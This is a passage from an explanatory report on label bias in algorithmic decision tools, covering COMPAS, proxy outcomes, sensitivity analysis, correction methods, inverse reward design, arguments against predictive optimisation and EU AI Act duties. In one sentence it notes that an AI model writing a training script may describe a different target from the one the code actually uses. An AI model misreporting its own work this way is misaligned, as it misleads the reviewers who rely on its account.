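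An outsider can run the test without the model's code but needs each person's score, recorded outcomes and impermissible characteristic. Journalists and researchers have had these data for COMPAS since ProPublica's investigation, but few agencies release their own.

### How much label bias would overturn a finding?

An analyst with no second measure can still ask how wrong the labels would have to be before a conclusion changed. This is a sensitivity analysis. In the south of the invented city, the inspectors recorded 200 damp flats, of which the model missed 40. Suppose they overlooked others, $h_0$ that the model did not flag and $h_1$ that it did. The share of damp flats that the model misses is then

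$$\frac{40+h_0}{200+h_0+h_1}$$

If the inspectors overlooked 200 damp flats, the model must have left at least 160 of them unflagged, because it flagged only 40 flats that the inspectors had recorded as dry. The model therefore misses between 50 and 60 per cent of damp flats, not 20 per cent, and the analyst can work this out without knowing which flats are damp. Even a much smaller bias could matter, since overlooking just 29 damp flats would raise the share missed to 30 per cent if the model flagged none of them. The office would then have to decide whether its inspectors could plausibly overlook one damp flat in eight.

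Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) applied this reasoning to COMPAS in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*. They called people who reoffended without a new arrest "hidden recidivists" and let $\alpha$ be their share of a group. To simplify the mathematics, they assumed that nobody was arrested by mistake and that the records for Black defendants were correct, so $\alpha$ stands for the extra hidden reoffending among White defendants.

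The defenders' finding that COMPAS was calibrated by race could fail with $\alpha$ at 4 per cent, depending on which White defendants were the hidden reoffenders, and might fail with $\alpha$ at 7 per cent whoever they were. With a different statistical test, the researchers found that 20 hidden reoffenders were enough to make the finding fail if all of them had a score of 8 out of 10. The number needed rose to 30 when the researchers allowed no more than a tenth of the reoffenders at any score to be hidden.

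The analysis also tests the common defence that unequal error rates merely reflect different rates of reoffending. If 12 per cent of White defendants had reoffended without it being recorded, both races would have reoffended at the same rate. For most ways of distributing these defendants across the scores, the racial gaps in error rates would then be larger than the recorded gaps.

Label bias can also make a sound tool look unfair. The risk score that the researchers built from Pennsylvania sentencing data appeared to overestimate the risk of White offenders. But the score could in fact be calibrated by race if 1,001 White reoffenders, or 6.9 per cent of all White reoffenders in the test data, had escaped arrest. If the state had adjusted the score to match the arrest records, it might have introduced a bias.

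A sensitivity analysis doesn't show how much label bias exists, and its ranges can be too wide to use. The recorded chance that a White reoffender outscored a non-reoffender was 0.69, but with $\alpha$ at 12 per cent the true figure could be from 0.51, hardly better than a coin toss, to 0.84. Outside evidence can narrow the range or suggest bias in the opposite direction. For robbery and assault, the later study of police records found that White offenders were more likely to be arrested, so an analyst studying violent crime should also consider extra hidden reoffending among Black defendants.

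This test requires less from an agency than the other statistical tests. An outsider can run it using only a published table of scores against recorded outcomes for each group, without personal records.

### Checks that need no model

People who have never seen the model can provide some of the most useful evidence about its target. They can start with the code book, which defines each field's permitted values and is often available through a freedom of information request. The COMPAS documentation, for example, defines recidivism as a new misdemeanour or felony arrest within two years, so a reader can see that the model's real target is arrest. Comparing older editions of a code book with the current one shows whether a definition has changed. But a code book contains the official rules, which staff may not follow.

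It helps to ask the clerks who fill in the field what they enter when no code fits and which code saves them work. A better check is to give ten clerks the same five invented cases and ask each to code them separately. If half enter "closed" for a tenant who has not answered two calls and half leave the file open, the label depends partly on who handled the complaint. An outsider needs the agency's permission to run this exercise, though former staff and unions may be willing to talk. Clerks may also be reluctant to admit to shortcuts when their managers judge them by the totals.

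Re-examining a random sample of closed files gives an estimate of how often closure meant a repair. In the original housing example, 40 of the 42 closed complaints from tenants with a steady phone number ended in a repair, but only 20 of the 48 from tenants without one did. Suppose the same rates held across the office's 5,400 closures a year, and a reviewer drew 100 closed files at random from each group. The reviewer would expect repairs in about 95 per cent of the first group, give or take 4 points, and in about 42 per cent of the second, give or take 10. Those 200 files would be enough to reveal the problem, which a held-out test could not do even with thousands.

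The reviewers should not see the model's scores, and two of them should read some of the same files so that the office can measure how often they disagree. They should also sample open files, in case some of those repairs are finished. A file contains only what somebody wrote down, so for complaints where contact simply stopped, the reviewer must call or visit the tenant. Tenants who were hard to reach before will be hard to reach again, and dropping them from the sample will make the repair rate look better than it is. Outsiders usually cannot open the files, but an official auditor or an ombudsman may have the power to.

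Anyone who obtains the training script can also check which column it uses as the target and which past cases it excludes. This check matters more when an AI model wrote the script, because the model's explanation may describe a different target from the one in the code. Zhang and Coston propose guidelines for reviewing such work, including checking the target and estimation method and listing the assumptions behind them. They have not yet tested whether the guidelines help. Vendors rarely publish their code, but an agency buying a model can ask for the script before signing the contract.

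## Correcting the target, or deciding not to predict

When an agency finds that its target field is a poor measure of what it cares about, the easiest remedy is to keep the target and change the model's inputs.

### Removing an input

Developers often give a model every input they have, on the theory that useful ones improve its predictions and useless ones do no harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, proved that this can fail when the target is a proxy. An input can improve predictions of the field while making predictions of the intended outcome worse. Their rule is to leave out an input $Z$ if, among people with the same other inputs $X$, it is correlated with the field $Y$ in one direction and with the intended outcome $Y^*$ in the other:

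$$\operatorname{sign}\operatorname{Cov}(Y,Z\mid X)=-\operatorname{sign}\operatorname{Cov}(Y^*,Z\mid X)$$

The proof covers models whose predictions are linear in $Z$, with error defined as the average squared difference between prediction and outcome.

They illustrate the rule with a simple model of policing. Let $Z$ be how heavily the police patrol a person's neighbourhood, $B_0$ and $B_1$ the person's past and future offending, and $A_0$ and $A_1$ their past and future arrests, all on a standard scale. Then

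$$B_t=\beta Z+\text{noise},\qquad A_t=\alpha Z+\gamma B_t+\text{noise}$$

A court wants to predict offending ($B_1$), but its model is trained on later arrests ($A_1$). Take two people with the same arrest record, one of whom lives in a heavily patrolled area. It takes fewer offences to build up that record where there are more police, so the person in that area has probably offended less than the other and will probably offend less in future. The police are still more likely to arrest them again, so among people with the same record, living in a heavily patrolled area predicts more arrests but less offending.

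The effect can be large. Suppose $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are 0.4, as in the paper, past and future offending have a correlation of 0.4, and neighbourhood has no effect on offending ($\beta=0$). The best predictions from past arrests and neighbourhood are then

$$\hat A_1=0.08A_0+0.37Z,\qquad \hat B_1=0.19A_0-0.08Z$$

A model trained on arrests relies mostly on the neighbourhood and gets the direction of its link to offending wrong. The model's score has a correlation of only 0.03 with future offending. Dropping the neighbourhood raises the correlation to 0.16, which is still poor.

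Applying the rule requires some idea of $\beta$, which the court cannot observe. With these settings, the signs differ only while $\beta$ is below about 0.09, but dropping the neighbourhood reduces the squared error until $\beta$ reaches about 0.38, so an input that passes the test may still do harm. The researchers also used records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large American county, with real rearrests and simulated offending. Leaving out whether the arrest was in a heavily policed district helped if they assumed that people arrested there offended less than others of the same age and record, but hurt if they assumed that those people offended considerably more.

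Health data gave a clearer result because they included a better measure of need. The researchers trained two models to predict future medical costs, using the synthetic hospital data that Obermeyer's team had released. One model used 150 inputs, while the other used 128 that covered only current health and left out past spending and demographic details. Whatever the size of the programme, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more patients who had at least three chronic conditions the following year.

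In the invented housing office, tenants with a steady phone number were less likely to have their complaint closed (84 per cent against 96) but more likely to get a repair (80 per cent against 40). Under the rule, the office should therefore drop the phone number. If the model has no other inputs, every complaint gets a score of 0.90, so the office picks 50 at random and can expect 30 repairs, up from 20. With a model trained on repairs, the office would keep the phone number and pick the 50 complaints that brought 40 repairs. Dropping an input limits the damage from a bad target, but it can also discard information that would be useful with a better target.

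### Correcting for known errors

To keep the phone number, the office needs to know how often closure and repair differ. Let $a$ be the chance that the field shows "yes" when the true answer is no, and $b$ the chance that it shows "no" when the true answer is yes. If these rates are the same for everyone and add up to less than 1, the true risk is

$$P(Y^*=1\mid x)=\frac{P(Y=1\mid x)-a}{1-a-b}$$

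The office closed every complaint that ended in a repair, so $b=0$. It also closed 30 of the 40 that did not end in one, so $a=0.75$. The formula turns the scores of 0.84 and 0.96 into 0.36 and 0.84, but the true repair rates are 0.80 and 0.40. The correction fails because the error rate differs between the groups. Among complaints that did not end in a repair, the office closed 2 of 10 from tenants with a steady number and 28 of 30 from other tenants. With a separate error rate for each group, the formula gives the true repair rates.

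Applying a single pair of error rates changes the scores but not their order, so an office that takes the 50 highest-scoring complaints would choose the same ones as before. The office needs to know which people the field is wrong about, as well as how often it is wrong.

Error rates can also depend on what the agency did. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) re-examined spending as a proxy for illness in the hospital data. Among patients without high medical need, 64 per cent of those enrolled in the extra-care programme had high costs, compared with 37 per cent of those not enrolled. Closer supervision adds to a patient's costs even when the patient is no sicker than others.

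Their method takes four inputs: people's characteristics, the agency's past decisions, the recorded outcomes and a pair of error rates for each decision. It weights cases by how unlikely the past decision was, as in one of the corrections for decision dependency in child welfare, and replaces the ordinary loss $\ell$ with a corrected one. For a case recorded as "yes" with prediction $f$, the corrected loss is

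$$\tilde\ell(f,1)=\frac{(1-a)\,\ell(f,1)-b\,\ell(f,0)}{1-a-b}$$

In the south of the invented city, the inspectors missed half the damp flats, so $a=0$ and $b=0.5$. The loss for a flat recorded as damp is then $2\ell(f,1)-\ell(f,0)$, which counts it as two damp flats and cancels one flat recorded as dry. This changes the recorded 200 damp and 800 dry flats to 400 and 600, which are the correct numbers.

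The method assumes that error rates are the same for everyone who received the same decision, an assumption the housing office's records would violate. It also needs the assumptions described for child welfare calls, including that no unrecorded factor influenced both the decision and the outcome. Guerdan and colleagues tested it on simulated data that met these conditions, with 60,000 records and five combinations of error rates.

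| What the model learned from (simulated data) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes, ignoring past decisions | 47–56% |
| True outcomes, ignoring past decisions | 60–62% |
| Recorded outcomes, allowing for past decisions | 51–75% |
| Both corrections, with estimated error rates | 65–69% |
| Both corrections, with known error rates | 73–75% |
| True outcomes under the relevant decision | 77% |

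Even with perfect labels, the model was only about 61 per cent accurate when it did not account for past decisions, so fixing one problem can leave most of the error. Accuracy also fell by several points when the method had to estimate the error rates.

To estimate the field's error rates, an analyst needs two facts from outside the records. Recorded risk plotted against true risk forms a straight line, which two known points determine. The analyst might know of a group with no risk, a group certain to have the outcome, or the true rate in the whole population. The researchers tested these options on data from a health insurance lottery in Oregon and a job-training trial, after adding errors to the labels. Using a no-risk group and the overall rate worked well. Assuming that some people were certain to have the outcome worked badly, because the highest estimated risk in the Oregon data was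 about 0.85. Even with perfect labels, that assumption would have led the analyst to conclude that the field missed 15 per cent of cases.

An agency could get the overall rate from random audits, as a tax authority can, or from a survey of crime victims. Re-examining randomly chosen files gives the error rates directly and can give them for each group. Using rates from another place is riskier, since a simple assault in Memphis was about half as likely to lead to an arrest as one in Nashville.

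### When the error rates are uncertain

An analyst who has only a rough idea of the error rates can use a range of values. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, treat each person's true outcome as unknown and model how it becomes a record. The analyst supplies the records, the form of that model, and a prior (a distribution of plausible values) for each unknown quantity. The predictions then reflect uncertainty about the error rates.

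Researchers tried this on an American health survey that asks people whether a doctor has diagnosed them with diabetes and also measures their blood sugar. An earlier study had estimated that 16 per cent of diabetics with health insurance, and 29 per cent of those without it, were undiagnosed. If 14 per cent of each group had diabetes, 11.8 per cent of insured people and 9.9 per cent of uninsured people would have a diagnosis. The uninsured would look healthier because fewer of them saw a doctor.

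The researchers trained their model on diagnoses, assuming that every diagnosis was correct and that uninsured people had to be sicker to receive one. Its risk estimates closely matched the true rates in both groups, whereas ordinary regression on diagnoses underestimated everyone's risk, especially that of uninsured people. The share of correct yes-or-no predictions rose only from 85.8 to 86.2 per cent. The main gain was in the accuracy of the risk estimates, which matters to a clinic that offers a test to everyone above a certain risk.

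Arrests are harder to correct for because they have no equivalent of the blood test. Mikhaeil and colleagues applied their method to the policing model above, where it did better than regression with or without the neighbourhood. But they had given it priors centred on the true values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Arrest records show only how much arrests rise with policing overall, which is $\alpha+\beta\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.4$, that sum is 0.4 if patrols have a strong effect on arrests and neighbourhood has none on offending ($\alpha=0.4$, $\beta=0$). It is also 0.4 if patrols matter less and people in heavily patrolled areas offend more ($\alpha=0.32$, $\beta=0.2$). When the researchers used the wrong $\beta$, the predictions were again biased by neighbourhood. They concluded that predictions of crime from arrests always depend on prior assumptions about crime. A correction may also require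 data on race or another protected characteristic, which the agency may not be legally allowed to use.

### Treating the field as evidence

Another approach, which comes from robotics, is to ask why someone chose the target. A designer writes a reward function, a formula that scores the robot's behaviour, and the robot normally treats it as the definition of its goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the formula as evidence of what the designer wanted, given the situations the designer had in mind.

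They assume that a designer is likely to pick a formula that produces good behaviour in the setting it was written for. Let $w$ be a possible set of true weights on the features of a route, such as how much grass it crosses. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer wrote down, and $\tilde\phi$ the average features of the routes that $\tilde w$ produces in that setting. Then

$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\propto\frac{\exp\!\left(k\,w^{\top}\tilde\phi\right)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

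Here $P(w)$ is the prior, $k$ measures how good the designer is at choosing weights, and $Z(w)$ adjusts for how well other formulas would have done under $w$.

In the experiments, a designer wants a simulated robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The practice maps contain no lava, so the robot would behave the same way on them whatever weight the designer gave to lava, and it cannot infer from that weight what the designer thinks of lava. The robot therefore draws several goals from a distribution of possible ones and picks a route that does well even under the least favourable of them. On new maps where 5 per cent of the squares were lava, it entered lava much less often than a robot that took the designer's weights literally. The method did less well when the robot saw the terrain only through software that had never been trained on lava. It also made the robot avoid unfamiliar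 things that the designer would have liked, such as a pot of gold.

These experiments did not use administrative records, and the central assumption fits them poorly. Nobody at the housing office chose the closure code because it would lead to repairs. The decisions to create the code and to predict it are good evidence about workload and convenience, but weak evidence about what the director wants for tenants.

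Even without the formula, an agency can check in which cases the field's original purpose and the agency's aim lead to the same entry. Among tenants with a steady phone number, closure nearly always followed a repair, so the closure code is strong evidence that a repair was made. Among other tenants, closure followed a repair less than half the time, so the office would do better to contact them than to rely on the code.

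An agency could also combine several fields. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) treats reward functions written separately for different settings as evidence about one goal. A housing office might similarly combine the closure code, a landlord's invoice and any later complaint about the same fault. Statistical offices already treat administrative values as evidence in this way, but they first need survey values that have been checked.

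### Collecting a new label

Sometimes a better label already exists. The maker of the hospital risk score removed most of the measured bias by combining spending with health data it already held. If no better label exists, the agency has to pay someone to observe the outcome.

The main drawback of random inspections is the staff time they take. Suppose the housing office chooses 600 complaints at random and each takes an inspector two hours, including travel and return visits when nobody is in. That is 1,200 hours, or about three quarters of one person's working year, and it leaves less time for urgent cases. In the invented damp example, 85 per cent of the flats the model flagged were damp, compared with 30 per cent of all flats. Inspectors would therefore find about 55 fewer damp flats for every 100 visits moved from flagged flats to random ones.

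In return, the office gets labels that do not depend on who complained loudly or whom the model flagged. It may not need many, since the 200 re-examined files that would reveal the fault in the closure field could also give rough error rates for each group. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest that a sample too small to train a model may still show which inputs to drop. A developer can train several models on the full records and use the sample to choose among them.

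Random checks also burden the public, since most of the people checked have done nothing wrong. Some experiments are unacceptable, such as leaving children in apparent danger to see what happens to them, but an agency can follow screened-out children through hospital records. New labels can also contain errors. If two inspectors disagree about what counts as serious damp, the office has to settle the definition before it trains a model on their answers.

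### The case against predicting

All these remedies assume that the agency should keep predicting. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that it usually should not. They define "predictive optimisation" as using machine learning to predict a person's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. The definition includes COMPAS and Allegheny's screening tool, but not PredPol, which ranks places, or software that applies written rules.

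They searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples and chose eight with serious consequences. They then checked whether seven objections applied to each. Several are familiar from earlier cases: the target may differ from the intended outcome, the training data may not represent the people the agency scores, and a good prediction may not show which action would help. They also object that statistical adjustments for fairness leave the causes of a disparity in place.

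Another objection is that people's lives are hard to predict with any method. In a long-running study of children, models with thousands of facts about each child predicted later well-being about as poorly as simple models with a few facts. A formula with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had 137. The same objection applies to Kleinberg's proposal to use predicted deaths to decide who gets a hip or knee replacement. Postponing surgery for the riskiest tenth of patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations, but it would also delay surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, nearly four in five of those postponed.

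The last two objections concern how people respond to scores. To challenge a score, a person needs an explanation of it and an official with time to review it. People may also change their behaviour to get a better score. One proposed system would have given kidneys to the patients expected to gain the most years of life. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to get a transplant, which would have weakened people's incentive to look after their kidneys.

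Wang and colleagues argue that fixing these problems removes much of what made prediction attractive. An agency that measures the effects of its actions may wait years for results, and one that hears appeals properly has to hire staff. They therefore want developers to show that a tool is accurate, fair and efficient before an agency uses it, rather than leaving critics to show that it is harmful, as happens now.

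They found some support for every objection in every case, but the evidence was partial or circumstantial in 34 of the 56 combinations of objection and case, which they attribute to secretive developers and a lack of research. The trial of a child welfare score in Colorado suggests that a tool with a flawed target can still help.

Critics of the paper's position can also point out that officials without a model still use the same records, as when a judge without a risk score reads the list of past arrests, and may read them badly. According to research reviewed in *Man and machine* (2026), judges released defendants with a 75 per cent risk of crime at nearly the same rate as defendants with a 48 per cent risk. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they released high-risk people accused of minor offences and treated low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous. The review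 also includes an estimate that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

These findings are a strong argument against assuming that human judgement is safer. But studies of this kind usually score predictions against later arrests or missed hearings. A judge who discounts arrests from a heavily policed district might be right about offending and still be counted as wrong. To compare staff with a model fairly, an agency needs an outcome that isn't defined by the model's target or by the staff's decisions.

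Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and often biased. They suggest simple public categories as one alternative. When Covid vaccines were scarce in the United States, officials gave priority by age, occupation and medical condition instead of calculating each person's risk of death. People could argue about the order and work out when their turn would come. Simple rules can still depend on bad fields. For example, South Africa's limit on grant applicants' bank deposits treated loans as income.

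Another of their alternatives is a partial lottery among people who meet a minimum standard. In the housing example, a lottery would do better than the model trained on closures, though worse than one trained on repairs. A lottery also produces a random sample, which the office could use to measure the errors in its records. But a lottery would be a poor way to decide whom to detain or which child to protect.

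Someone who rejects the wider case against prediction can still reasonably demand evidence from developers. This evidence matters most when a high score leads to an investigation or detention, because the person affected cannot go to another agency. An office that uses a score to offer help can accept more uncertainty.

### Duties to state the objective

To meet that demand, a developer must first state what the model predicts and what the agency takes the prediction to mean. Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers data governance, requires developers of high-risk systems to address their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure. For the housing office, the assumption would be that a closed complaint means a solved problem, and writing it down would give a reviewer a specific claim to check.

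The duty does not apply yet. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that a new regulation postponed the date for the main group of high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and left the data governance duties unchanged. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), gives 2028 as the year the whole Act takes effect. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that Brussels has only given itself more time.

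Even when the duty applies, a developer could describe the closure field accurately without showing that closure is a good measure of repair. Showing that would require a check such as re-examining the files.

Public registers of algorithms could let outsiders see the target too, but only if each entry names the field the model predicts. A statement of purpose can leave that out, as Allegheny County's web page does when it mentions harm but not placement. An entry for the housing office's model could read: "Predicts whether staff will mark a complaint as closed. Staff do this either when the landlord makes the repair or when the tenant stops replying." A tenant could understand that and ask the office how many of its closures were repairs.
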